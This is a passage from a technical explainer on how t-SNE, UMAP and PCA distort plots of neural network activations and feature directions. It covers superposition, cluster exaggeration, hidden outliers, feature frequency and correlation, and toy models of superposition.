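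The bandwidth explains most of the disagreement. If 2σ² is fixed at 1, two neighbours at squared distances of 1.99 and 2 have affinities that differ by a factor of e⁰·⁰¹, or about 1%, which gives t-SNE almost no basis for placing one closer than the other. If 2σ² is 0.002, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. A perplexity of 30 in a dataset of thousands of points requires unequal affinities, so t-SNE narrows the bandwidth until tiny differences in distance produce large differences in affinity. This fails only when the distances are exactly equal, because every bandwidth then gives equal affinities.

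The two results also concern different plots. Li and Mossel describe the arrangement with the lowest possible loss, which a real run may never reach because it can stop at a local minimum. Bergam and colleagues include every stationary arrangement, and they choose the data to suit the plot. Their proof takes the dataset behind a given plot, shrinks it and adds a constant, so the nearly equidistant data still contain the original groups at a smaller scale. The proof therefore doesn't show that random irregularities in the distances would produce convincing clusters.

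Li and Mossel also ran t-SNE with the usual perplexity of 30 on random points from spheres of various dimensions. In 20 dimensions, the points drew together during early exaggeration and spread out again afterwards. The finished plot shrank noticeably only in their example with 100,000 dimensions. But by five dimensions, many points in the plot already sat beside others that had not been close to them on the sphere. When Li and Mossel kept only points from two opposite caps of the 20-dimensional sphere, t-SNE separated the caps correctly but lost the arrangement of points inside each.

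### Feature directions in a wide layer

Feature directions in superposition are close to equidistant. Random unit vectors illustrate this in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The cosine similarity c between two of them averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.02. The distance between them, √(2 − 2c), is therefore typically about 1.41 ± 0.015, a variation of 1%.

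Among 16,384 such directions, each will have a few that are closer to it by chance. The nearest typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.08 and the thirtieth nearest about 0.06. With 2σ² fixed at 1, the nearest would get an affinity only about 1.2 times that of a perpendicular direction. A perplexity of 30 lowers 2σ² to roughly 0.01, which raises that ratio to more than ten million. In a direction plot, t-SNE will therefore treat the thirty or so nearest directions as close neighbours and the rest as unrelated, although all of them are nearly perpendicular to the direction in question.

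This enlarges small differences, but directions that are neighbours by chance rarely form a group. If directions A and B both have a cosine similarity of 0.07 with C, that alone gives A and B an expected cosine similarity of only 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.005. A and B are no more likely than other pairs to be neighbours, so t-SNE has little to gather into a cluster. This is consistent with the single-cell network described earlier, where UMAP drew the nearly perpendicular latents as a shapeless cloud.

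Suppose that each pair in a group of twenty latents has a cosine similarity of 0.1. Their squared distances are 1.8, so they are only 5% closer together than perpendicular directions. But 0.1 is nearly five standard deviations above the average for random directions, and each of the twenty will usually have the other nineteen as its nearest neighbours. Random directions would almost never form such a group. If t-SNE draws it as a tight island, the island reflects a real but slight regularity in the directions.

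Twenty latents with cosine similarities of 0.9 could form much the same island as twenty with similarities of 0.1. The difference matters for superposition because an active feature adds 0.9 times its value to the readout of each of the others when the similarities are 0.9, but only 0.1 times its value when they are 0.1. A reader who mistook the 0.1 group for the 0.9 group would overestimate the interference ninefold, and might well conclude that the network has one feature where it has twenty almost separate ones.

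### Breaks in continuous shapes

t-SNE and UMAP do sometimes create divisions that the data lack, mostly by cutting up something continuous. Li and Mossel gave t-SNE 1,000 points on a circle in the plane, which needed no reduction at all, and the default settings produced a curve with two loose ends. *FUnc-SNE* (2025) traces such breaks to the same slow-falling curve that widens the gaps between clusters, which also fragments continuous surfaces "like dry soil".

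Chari and Pachter (2023) give two more examples in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*. When they applied UMAP to a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, separate islands appeared for some settings of the number of neighbours. They also fitted a map to single-cell data with UMAP, then used that map to plot uniformly random points. The points took on a false structure resembling that of the cells.

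These failures are a particular risk for activation plots. A feature with a continuous value, such as the length of a sentence or the date of an event, may spread activations along a curve. If t-SNE cuts the curve into three pieces, the plot shows three clusters where the network has one continuous feature. Fitting a map to activations from one set of texts and then adding activations from another could also make the second set appear to have the first set's groups.

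### Added points and hidden outliers

A plot can also hide strong clusters, sometimes because of a single extra point. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE showed two clusters until the researchers added one point at the average of all the others. The clusters then disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while a PCA plot of the same data barely changed. The effect persisted with 5,000 points.

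When points in many dimensions are nearly equidistant, their average is much closer to each of them than they are to one another. If the squared distances between them are all 1, the squared distance from each point to the average is only about ½. Adding the average to the dataset therefore gives every point the same nearest neighbour. At a perplexity of 30, this added point receives about 55% of each point's affinity if the other 399 points share the rest equally. Attraction towards a common centre then overwhelms each point's slightly stronger attraction to its own cluster. At a perplexity of 1, the added point receives all the affinity, and Bergam and colleagues prove that a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 and one with no clusters can then have the same stationary plots. In their tests, UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, though several could still distort its clusters.

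Another test of the attack used an activation plot of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, with each article represented by 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 points, placed to connect the topics, halved the articles' silhouette score in the t-SNE plot.

Some activations may have a similar effect to points added on purpose. The squared distance between two activations of equal length with no features in common is twice their squared length. An activation close to zero, from a token with few active features, is only about half as far from each in squared distance, so it could be the nearest neighbour of many unrelated tokens. Direction plots are safer if all directions have length one, because no direction can have a cosine similarity above 1/√n with every one of n perpendicular directions. For 2,304 perpendicular directions the limit is about 0.02, no more than a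 typical overlap by chance.

t-SNE makes the opposite error with outliers, drawing them too close to everything else. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the gap between it and the remaining points, divided by the width of the remaining points (or by 1, if that width is smaller). They prove that in a large stationary plot this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In practice it seldom exceeded 0.2. The outlier stays close because its own affinities tie it to the group.

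In a dataset of 5,050 financial transactions, the 50 fraudulent ones lay well away from the rest. PCA mostly kept them separate, while t-SNE mixed them with the others. UMAP tends to place outliers deep inside clusters, while t-SNE tends to place them at the edges. A point at the edge of a cluster in an activation plot may therefore be an ordinary member of that cluster or an input unlike any other in the sample.

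### The dispute over single-cell plots

Biologists have argued hardest about whether to use these plots at all, because papers on single-cell genomics rely on them heavily. Each dot represents a cell, described by the activity of thousands of genes, and researchers use the clusters to identify cell types. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents software for displaying errors in such plots. It calls the methods controversial and says that one of their faults is exaggerating differences between clusters.

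Chari and Pachter want biologists to stop using the plots for exploration. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest neighbours by gene activity. The average Jaccard dissimilarity, the fraction of cells in the two sets combined that appear in only one of them, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, a cell keeps about 14 of its 30 neighbours. They also found about 2.5 million small groups of cells in which every cell was equally distant from the others. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but both kinds of group looked the same in the UMAP plot.

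Chari and Pachter's best-known argument uses plots shaped like an elephant. They wrote a program, Picasso, that arranges cells in any chosen outline while trying to preserve distances. They then measured how well the elephant plots preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. These plots did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better, so Chari and Pachter concluded that the shapes in the usual plots are arbitrary too.

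Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion. Both scores measure how well a plot preserves distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to do. The paper added measures more relevant to reading clusters. In the t-SNE and UMAP plots, over 90% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours were of its own type, though the plots recovered only 15% to 40% of its original nearest neighbours. For PCA and the elephant, the figures were below 62% and below 5%.

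The cell types in this test came from clustering the same data, which is a weakness. Chari and Pachter had pointed out that common software gives the clustering program and UMAP the same graph of neighbours, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Lause and colleagues addressed this problem by simulating cells whose types they knew in advance. t-SNE and UMAP separated the true types, but PCA and the elephant-shaped embedding did not.

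The clusters in the plots also had much higher silhouette scores than the same groups in the original data. Lause and colleagues think this suggests that distances between thousands of gene measurements are too noisy to be worth preserving. Bergam and colleagues consider a higher score in the plot than in the data to be exaggeration. Both readings can be correct, since the invariance that removes noise also removes evidence of how weak a separation is.

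Lause and colleagues argue more convincingly that the plots are less arbitrary than an embedding shaped like an elephant. Both sides accept that the plots distort distances, and both advise against using them for quantitative analysis. They disagree about using the plots for exploration, which Lause and colleagues endorse if researchers then check each idea against the original data. This is harder to do for neural features, because a cluster of latents usually has no agreed label to compare it with, whereas the cell types in these tests were known or at least widely accepted.

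### Neighbours that no flat plot can keep

Better software cannot fully resolve the dispute, because some patterns of neighbours do not fit in a plane under any method. Suppose that a general chemistry latent has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with each of twenty specific ones, for acids, alloys and so on, and that the twenty are perpendicular to one another. A faithful plot would put the twenty dots less than some distance r from the general latent and at least r from each other. Two dots inside a circle of radius r can be at least r apart only if the angle between them, seen from the centre, is more than 60°, so at most five dots can meet both conditions. The other fifteen must either lie outside the circle or sit too close to latents with which they have no overlap.

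Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) generalise this argument in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*. They start from a graph that links neighbouring points and ask how many dimensions a map needs to keep linked points within a threshold distance and all other pairs beyond it. For nearly all graphs on n points, the number grows in proportion to log n, even if the map can use any notion of distance and the distances for linked and unlinked pairs may overlap somewhat. Graphs in which each point has only a few neighbours need almost as many dimensions. Clusters do little to reduce the number unless every point in a cluster is a neighbour of every other, and even that does not help if the map must leave a gap between the distances for linked and unlinked pairs.

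The theorem describes how the number of dimensions needed grows, and the minimum it guarantees is small for plots of ordinary size. For 16,384 points with 30 neighbours each, the formula gives about 1.7 dimensions, which doesn't rule out a flat plot. The argument about dots in a circle does rule out a flat plot for most such graphs, because a point's 30 neighbours are seldom neighbours of one another. Real data may be easier to plot flat than a typical random graph, particularly if the points lie on a smooth surface, a case that Snoeck and colleagues leave open.

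The result from Snoeck and colleagues also concerns individual neighbours rather than whole clusters, so it is compatible with the proofs that t-SNE can display well-separated groups. It requires every pair in the map to be correct, and does not establish how many neighbourhoods a flat plot could preserve if some errors were allowed. In the single-cell plots that Lause and colleagues tested, even the best method lost more than 60% of the nearest neighbours.

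## How frequency and co-occurrence shape plots of activations

Each dot in an activation plot is one input. An input's neighbours in the original space depend on which features it shares with other inputs, how strong those features are, and how many other inputs have them. A two-dimensional plot can only keep or lose those neighbours.

### The distance between two activations

Take two inputs with activations h = Σ fᵢwᵢ and h′ = Σ f′ᵢwᵢ, and write dᵢ for the difference fᵢ − f′ᵢ. Subtracting one activation from the other gives Σ dᵢwᵢ, in which every feature with the same value on both inputs has dropped out. If all the directions have length one, the squared distance is

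‖h − h′‖² = Σ dᵢ² + 2 Σ dᵢdⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. When the directions are nearly perpendicular, the terms in that sum are small, and since some are positive and some negative they partly cancel. What remains is approximately Σ (fᵢ − f′ᵢ)².

If each feature is either off or on with strength 1, the squared distance between two inputs is the number of features on which they differ. A French sentence about a dog and a past-tense French sentence about a train differ on "dog", "train" and "past tense", so their squared distance is 3. Both are in French, so that feature adds nothing. The distance does not depend on which features differ, so two sentences that differ on three other features are just as far apart.

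### Frequency and the average distance

Suppose that a feature is on with strength a for a share p of the inputs and off for the rest. It separates two randomly chosen inputs only when exactly one of them has it, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The feature therefore adds 2p(1 − p)a² to the mean squared distance:

| Share of inputs with the feature | Added to the mean squared distance, for a = 1 |
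|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0 |

A feature that is always on at the same strength adds the same vector to every activation. This leaves the distances between activations unchanged, so a plot based on Euclidean distance cannot show the feature, however much the network relies on it. A feature that is on for 99% of inputs affects distances as much as one that is on for 1%, but the few inputs without the more frequent feature are the ones that stand out.

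In general, a feature adds twice the variance of its value to the average squared distance between activations, so even an always-active feature can affect the plot if its strength varies. PCA looks for the directions of greatest variance, so it favours features that are strong and active on a moderate share of inputs.

The mean squared distance between inputs understates the effect of a rare feature on the inputs that have it. A feature on 0.1% of inputs would have to be more than 14 times as strong as one on 30% to add as much to the mean. But the rare feature adds a² to the squared distance between each input that has it and nearly every other input in the sample. t-SNE and UMAP work from each point's own neighbours, so if enough points have a rare feature, it can affect these plots at a strength that would leave no trace on the first two axes of PCA.

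### Ten, a hundred and three thousand points

For example, an activation plot might show 10,000 inputs with a perplexity of 30, so that each point has about 30 effective neighbours. Three features are active on 0.1%, 1% and 30% of the inputs, or 10, 100 and 3,000 points. We assume for now that each feature is strong enough to make any two inputs that share it closer to each other than to inputs without it.

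Each of the ten points has only nine others to fill a neighbourhood of thirty, so some of its affinity has to go to points outside the group. Under the perplexity condition, this share is at least 12% even if all the outside points are equally far away, and about 70% if the nearest of them are hardly further away than the nine. The ten points may form a small clump, or they may be scattered among whichever other inputs are closest.

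Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, produced the same effect on a larger scale. They generated 15,500 points in 50 dimensions from fifteen round clouds: five of 100 points, five of 1,000 and five of 2,000. With a perplexity of 30, t-SNE drew the five smallest clouds as separate islands. With a perplexity of 155, which exceeds the 99 neighbours each point has within a small cloud, those five clouds moved together.

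They also saw this in real data, in a plot of 27,499 mouse retina cells. Several rare but very distinct cell types landed in the middle, though one would expect them at the edge. Kobak and Berens had started the plot from PCA and combined a perplexity of 30 with one of about 275. They explain that a small group contributes too little variance to stand apart on the first two PCA axes, and that a large perplexity then ties it to unrelated clusters.

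*Meeting the Challenges of High-Dimensional Single-Cell Data Analysis in Immunology* recommends thinning the data according to density, so that rare cell types can form their own clusters instead of disappearing into abundant ones. Thinning activations in the same way would help with rare features, but the size of a cluster in the plot would no longer reflect how frequent the feature is.

The feature with 100 points forms the most cohesive group. Each point's thirty neighbours can all come from the other 99 points, and thirty is a large enough share of the group to keep it connected.

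In a group of 3,000 points, thirty neighbours are only 1%, and two points from different parts of the group may have almost no affinity for each other. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* reports this at a perplexity of 30 even in data that cluster well. Any structure inside the group can then split it. If the 3,000 inputs are all in French, the recipes, court rulings and football reports may each form an island, and nothing in the plot would show that they share a language.

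van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, measured how much perplexity a large group needs. Their data were 19,029 nerve fibres from a brain, each described by 40 numbers and labeled as part of one of eight bundles. At a perplexity of 30, t-SNE broke the bundles into several islands each. The researchers then looked for the perplexity at which the members of each class would be linked to one another, directly or through other members, without many links to other classes. The best value for all eight classes together was 606, but one large class needed 1,331. At 4,609, a value they tried in order to make that class denser still, three other classes ran close to it and to each other. No single perplexity suited every class, and features whose frequencies differ a thousandfold would be harder to accommodate than eight classes of fibres.

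A much smaller example in the same paper has three well-separated groups of 50 points. At a perplexity of 2, each group broke into many pieces, although every link was between members of the same group. At 5 the groups held together, and they stayed pure up to 68. At 149, the largest value possible for 150 points, only 37% of the link strength remained inside the groups. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) likewise reports that many spurious sub-clusters appear at small perplexities and that very large perplexities may merge clusters.

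Size alone does not break up a group, however. Kobak and Berens generated clouds of 2,000 points that stayed whole at a perplexity of 30, presumably because they were round and had no inner structure to split along. The optimisation can also break up a group. In plots of well over 100,000 points, t-SNE with its default step size often cuts continuous clusters into fragments, and larger steps largely prevent this. Kobak and Berens also describe clusters swelling at that size until little white space remains even between well-separated ones. A plot of a million tokens may therefore look like one continuous mass when a plot of 10,000 of the same tokens has clearly separate clusters.

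### One shared feature and a bundle of ten

So far we have assumed that the features are strong. Whether the inputs that activate an ordinary feature cluster together depends on what else is active. As a second example, suppose every input has exactly 40 active features, all of strength 1, and the feature directions are random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B. Also suppose the network has so many features that two inputs normally share no active ones.

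Two such inputs, each with 40 active features and none in common, differ on 80 features, so their squared distance is about 80. Sharing one feature reduces it to about 78, while sharing a bundle of ten features that always fire together reduces it to about 60.

The overlaps between directions add noise to these figures. The 80 features form 3,160 pairs, each with a random cosine similarity whose standard deviation is 1/√2304 = 1/48. Each pair counts twice in the squared distance, so the total noise has a standard deviation of 2 × √3160 / 48, or about 2.3. Roughly a quarter of this variance comes from the length of the first input's activation, which is the same for all its neighbours and cancels when we rank them. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 2.0. A single shared feature therefore brings two inputs closer by one standard deviation of the noise, and a bundle of ten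 by about ten.

How much this matters depends on how many inputs share the feature. If we treat the noise as normally distributed, we can work out how many of an input's thirty nearest neighbours will have the same feature, or the same bundle:

| Inputs with it, out of 10,000 | By chance | One shared feature | Bundle of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 9 | 27 | 30 |

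A feature that is active on only ten inputs has almost no effect on which inputs are neighbours. Sharing the feature brings the ten slightly closer together, but each has thousands of unrelated inputs around it, and a few dozen of those are closer by chance than the nine that share the feature. When a feature is active on 3,000 inputs, the same slight closeness is enough to shape neighbourhoods, because many of the inputs that share the feature are also close by chance. Frequent features therefore dominate neighbourhoods even when they are no stronger than rare ones.

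The 3,000 inputs with the feature would probably form a dense patch with a blurred edge rather than a clearly separate island. Inputs without the feature have nothing in common, so about nine of their thirty nearest neighbours will have the feature by chance.

Inputs that activate a bundle of ten features at once can form a small clump even when they are rare, whereas inputs that share only a single rare feature stay scattered. Each of the ten inputs with the bundle is closer to the other nine than to any other input, and about 85% of its affinity is with those nine.

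A bundle of ten weak features that always fire together adds exactly as much to the squared distance as one feature of strength √10, or about 3.2. t-SNE and UMAP receive only the pairwise distances, so no setting of either method could distinguish the bundle from one strong feature. In t-SNE, the size of the gap does not help much either, because adding a constant to the squared distances makes no difference. Squared distances of 80, 78 and 60 have the same effect as 22, 20 and 2.

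Each feature would be easier to see if fewer were active. With eight active features in 768 dimensions, unrelated inputs have a squared distance of 16, and a shared feature lowers it to 14, with noise of about 0.8. These figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the distances in any particular model, because real activations depart from all the assumptions behind them. Strengths differ, overlaps are not random, and some features are so common that most pairs of inputs share a few.

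### Two correlated features

Few features fire in perfect bundles. The phi coefficient, which is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that are always on together, covers the cases in between. Suppose that features A and B are each on for 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs and that x inputs have both. Then 1,000 − x have only A, as many have only B, and 8,000 + x have neither. The phi coefficient is

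φ = (x(8,000 + x) − (1,000 − x)²) / (1,000 × 9,000) = (x − 100) / 900

so x = 100 + 900φ, which gives these counts:

| | φ = 0 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 100 | 910 |
| Only A | 900 | 90 |
| Only B | 900 | 90 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 8,910 |

Assume that both features have strength a, that their directions are perpendicular, and that the other features are weak enough for the groups to show. At φ = 0, the plot may have an island for A without B, another for B without A, and a small one for inputs with both, so the inputs with A are split between two islands. In activation space, the squared distance from the group with both features to each of the other two groups is a², and the squared distance between those two is 2a².

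At φ = 0.9, most inputs with either A or B are in one island of 910. Every input there has both features, so a reader can't tell from those inputs which feature formed the island. The reader would need the 180 inputs that have only one of the features, but these may be in two small islands nearby, or at the edge of the large one, where they might be mistaken for noise.

Correlation between two features changes how the variance divides between directions but not the mean squared distance, to which each feature adds 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × a² = 0.18a². The variance is 0.09a²(1 + φ) along the sum of the two feature directions and 0.09a²(1 − φ) along their difference. The two are equal at φ = 0. At φ = 0.9 they are 0.171a² and 0.009a², so the direction that both features share has 19 times the variance of the direction that separates them, and PCA will rank it much higher.

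Prieto and colleagues observed this kind of concentration in their word data. When each sample covered a longer stretch of text, more words were active per sample, yet fewer principal components were needed to account for 95% of the variance.

If the directions of A and B have cosine similarity c, the squared distance is 2a²(1 + c) between an input with both features and an input with neither, and 2a²(1 − c) between an input with only A and one with only B. With c = 0.3, these are 2.6a² and 1.4a². A positive overlap therefore moves inputs with both features further from inputs with neither and brings the two single-feature groups closer together, which makes A and B harder to tell apart. Inputs with both features stay at a squared distance of a² from each single-feature group, because they differ from it by only one feature.

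### Frequency and strength in trained networks

The frequencies in these illustrations are not extreme. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) counted how often latents fired in 500,000 samples. One latent was active on 99.3% of them, and by the formula above it would add no more to the mean squared distance than an equally strong latent active on 0.7%. Another latent, for an elevated hemidiaphragm (one side of the muscle below the lungs), fired on 159 samples, or 0.03%. Its label predicted its activity better than most, with a score of 0.97 out of 1, but a plot of 10,000 random samples would contain about three dots with that feature. The study found no correlation between how often a latent fired and how well its label predicted its activity, so rarity is no reason to regard a feature as unimportant or vague.

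*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured the distribution of firing frequencies across latents in three autoencoders of different sizes, using 100,000 tokens. In the middle of the range, frequency fell with rank approximately as a power law, with an exponent between −1.0 and −1.2. With an exponent of −1, the latent ranked 1,000th fires a tenth as often as the one ranked 100th. The rarest latents fired less often than the power law predicts.

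The same study fitted power laws to the latents' mean squared activations, which combine frequency and strength, and got exponents between −1.03 and −1.27. A rare latent adds almost exactly twice its mean squared activation to the mean squared distance. If the exponent were −1 throughout, the top 100 of 10,000 latents would account for about half the total. A minority of features therefore probably determines most of the large-scale layout of an activation plot, and the many remaining features mainly add noise.

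In at least one network, rarer features partly offset their rarity by firing more strongly. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 32,000 latents on DINOv2, an image model from Meta that computes a 768-number activation for each patch of an image. The autoencoder uses eight latents per activation on average. Latents that fired less often tended to have higher average values when they did fire, though these averages varied a good deal even among latents of similar frequency.

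In the formula, p is lower for rarer latents but a² is higher. The rare latents in DINOv2 should therefore be more likely to form islands than in the equal-strength illustration, if the sample includes enough patches with each one. The frequent latents should dominate a little less.

Three latents did not fit the pattern. They fired weakly across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the image. If their strength were constant, they would have no visible effect on a plot, but it must vary with position to encode it. This variation makes patches from the same side of different photographs slightly more similar. A gradient across a cluster in a plot of DINOv2 patches may therefore reflect the patches' positions in the image rather than their content.

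Fel and colleagues also checked whether the latents fall into groups that fire together. They computed the eigenvalues of the table of co-activations. Distinct groups would have produced a few dominant eigenvalues or a sudden drop, but the eigenvalues declined smoothly. Clean groups like the invented group of ten may therefore be rare in this model, and partial correlations spread over many latents may be more typical. Co-activation is also only weakly related to how similar the latents' directions are in DINOv2, so the assumption of perpendicular directions is less artificial there than it might seem.

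### What the activation atlas averages

The *activation atlas*, from 2019, is an early and well-known form of activation plot for image classifiers. Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) summarize the method in *TopoAct*. The atlas takes one layer's activations for a very large number of images and arranges them in the plane with t-SNE or UMAP. It then divides the plane into small cells, averages the activations in each cell, and generates a picture of what the network responds to at that average activation. The finished plot shows these pictures, arranged by cell, instead of individual dots.

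Averaging also introduces a frequency effect, because a feature's strength in a cell's average is its usual strength multiplied by the share of the cell's inputs that have it. If a cell contains 200 activations, a feature of strength 1 on all of them stays at 1, while a feature of strength 5 on four of them shrinks to 0.1. A rare, strong feature like those common in DINOv2 would hardly influence the picture unless t-SNE or UMAP had placed its inputs in the same cell.

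Always-active features, by contrast, have no influence on where the cells are, but they are in every average at full strength, so they can influence every picture on the map. Averaging also reduces interference from features that only a few of the inputs have, which probably makes the pictures clearer than those from single activations.

Rathore and colleagues object that averaging over neighbours in the plane introduces errors wherever the plot has distorted the neighbourhoods. If half the inputs in a cell have only feature A and the other half have only feature B, and they share the cell only because the plot lacked room to separate them, their average has both features at half strength. The picture made from that average would combine A and B, although no input in the cell has both, and would be identical to the picture for a cell in which every input had both at half strength.

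Their own program, TopoAct, groups the activations before any flattening. It sorts them by length into overlapping ranges, clusters them within each range, and links clusters that share members. It also shows pictures of individual activations next to the picture of the cluster's average, so a user can see whether the average resembles any of the inputs behind it. The averages are still weighted towards whatever is common in the cluster.

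### Experiments with known features

To test these effects directly, researchers could vary the frequencies and correlations of the features in a network's training data and plot the activations each time. No published experiment appears to do this. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) came closest in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They controlled the features and plotted the activations, but kept the features independent of one another.

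The simplest networks in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) received 32 yes-or-no inputs and had to report two features. The easy feature copied a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. Each feature was on half the time, and the networks learned both perfectly. In the layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Since the two were equally frequent and variance scales with the square of strength, this gap corresponds to a roughly threefold difference in strength.

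On the first two PCA axes, the activations formed two clusters according to the easy feature. The hard feature made no visible difference there but appeared on the third axis. Each time Lampinen and colleagues added another easy feature, the hard one moved back one axis, so with four easy features it appeared on the sixth.

t-SNE did better at first. With one easy feature, the clusters separated by both features, because t-SNE can use a small but consistent difference in distance that PCA leaves for a later axis. With four easy features, a reader without labels would have had trouble noticing that a fifth feature was there. Four independent yes-or-no features already produce 16 combinations, and the fifth splits each of them in two. The islands in such a plot correspond to combinations of features, so their number says little about how many features the network has.

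In one of these networks, half of the output depended on the hard feature, even though the plot did not show it. When the researchers shifted the activations along that feature's direction, the network's answers about it flipped, while its answers about the easy feature stayed the same. Flipping the answers about the hard feature took a smaller shift than flipping those about the easy one.

Another experiment varied frequency by training networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind on for 50% of the data and the other for 10%. Within each kind, the rarer feature explained less of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to training, in which a frequent feature produces more updates, so the network learns it earlier and represents it more strongly.

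Part of the difference, however, comes from frequency alone. At equal strength, a feature on 10% of inputs has a variance of 0.09, against 0.25 for a feature on 50%. The rarer feature would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to have the same variance. Its smaller share of variance therefore does not prove that the network represents it more weakly when it is on, and the result is compatible with DINOv2, where rare latents are stronger. The distinction matters less for a plot, because PCA depends on the variance in either case. The experiment includes no plots of these networks, and with so few features it involves little or no superposition.

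Two other studies cover parts of the missing experiment. Prieto and colleagues trained on words with real frequencies and correlations, then plotted the directions, rather than the activations, of the 4,000 most frequent words. UMAP, t-SNE and PaCMAP all showed similar clusters. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from known features with chosen frequencies, strengths and correlations. In one test, it raised the scale of random correlations from 0 to 0.25 and trained several autoencoder designs at each level. Most of them explained more of the variance as correlation increased, which fits earlier findings that autoencoders can improve their reconstructions by mixing correlated features into one latent. Varying the amount of superposition had a larger effect. The benchmark tests autoencoders and does not plot the activations, but running t-SNE and UMAP on data from its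 generator would be an easy way to do the missing experiment.

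## How training places correlated and frequent features

A direction plot has one dot per feature, so features can form a genuine cluster only if training gave them overlapping directions. Whether training does this depends on which features occur together, how often each one occurs, and how many dimensions the layer has. Researchers have learned this mostly from small networks, where they choose the features and can read every direction from the weights.

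### Toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained networks small enough to draw. Each network takes a list f of n feature values, compresses it into m numbers, and tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wf, f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions wᵢ, and the network uses W both to store the features and to read them back. Each feature is zero on most inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)², where Iᵢ weights feature i by its importance.

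When the features were independent, equally important and equally rare, their directions settled into regular shapes: opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms (a cube with one face twisted by 45°). A network with 30 dimensions can contain many of these shapes, each in its own few dimensions and at right angles to the rest.

The ReLU accounts for most of this. If only feature j is active, the readout of any other feature i is proportional to wᵢ · wⱼ. The ReLU sets a negative readout to zero, which is the correct value, but a positive readout is an error, so training pushes directions at least 90° apart where possible. Neighbours in a pentagon are only 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31. In that case the network learns a slightly negative offset b, which removes the small false readouts, and slightly longer directions, which compensate for the offset's reduction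 of the true readouts.

Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes i itself. For an opposite pair this is 1 / (1 + 1) = ½. For a triangle it is 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and for a pentagon ⅖. The exact shapes depend on the model. Shi and colleagues describe a related network with a quadratic loss that favours one large block of overlapping directions where the ReLU network forms small shapes.

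The feature directions in such a network would give t-SNE or UMAP almost nothing to cluster. In a network made of opposite pairs, every direction is equally far from all the others except its own partner, which is further away. In a pentagon, each direction has two near neighbours, so t-SNE or UMAP could draw at most a scatter of small rings.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on correlated features, in pairs that were always active together but had unrelated values. With two such pairs in a plane, training placed partners at right angles, where they can't interfere. With three pairs, the plane had no room for this, and the six directions formed a hexagon with partners side by side. When the features were active more often, the partners merged into one direction, and the network no longer represented the difference between them. Features that were never active together tended to take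 opposite directions.

A larger network had two sets of features, and the features within each set always fired together. Their directions were nearly perpendicular within each set, so most of the overlap was between features from different sets. A plot of the feature directions would therefore not show either set as a cluster.

### Same direction or opposite directions

The smallest example of how co-occurrence changes the best arrangement has two features, A and B, that share one dimension. Each is on, with value 1, for a fraction p of the inputs, and both are on for a fraction q.

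With directions +1 and −1, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension, the readout fails only when both are on, and the expected error is 2q. Now give both features the same direction, with length 1/√2. Each readout is (f_A + f_B)/2, which is exactly right when both are on and when both are off. When only one is on, both readouts are ½ and the squared errors add up to ½. This happens on a share 2(p − q) of the inputs, so the expected error is p − q. For features that are each on for 1% of inputs:

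| Share of A's inputs that also have B | Error with opposite directions | Error with the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 1% (independent) | 0.0002 | 0.0099 |
| 33% | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 90% | 0.0180 | 0.0010 |
| 100% | 0.0200 | 0 |

Opposite directions are better for A and B unless more than a third of the inputs that have A also have B, in which case the same direction is better. For features this rare, that threshold corresponds to a phi coefficient of about 0.33.

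The rule applies even when features coincide by chance. Two independent features that are each on for more than a third of inputs coincide often enough for a shared direction to be the better solution. Shi and colleagues cite an exact calculation by Tom McGrath for a toy network without the offset b, in which two important, often active features can end up with nearly the same direction although their values are unrelated. An overlap between two very frequent features is therefore weak evidence that they are correlated.

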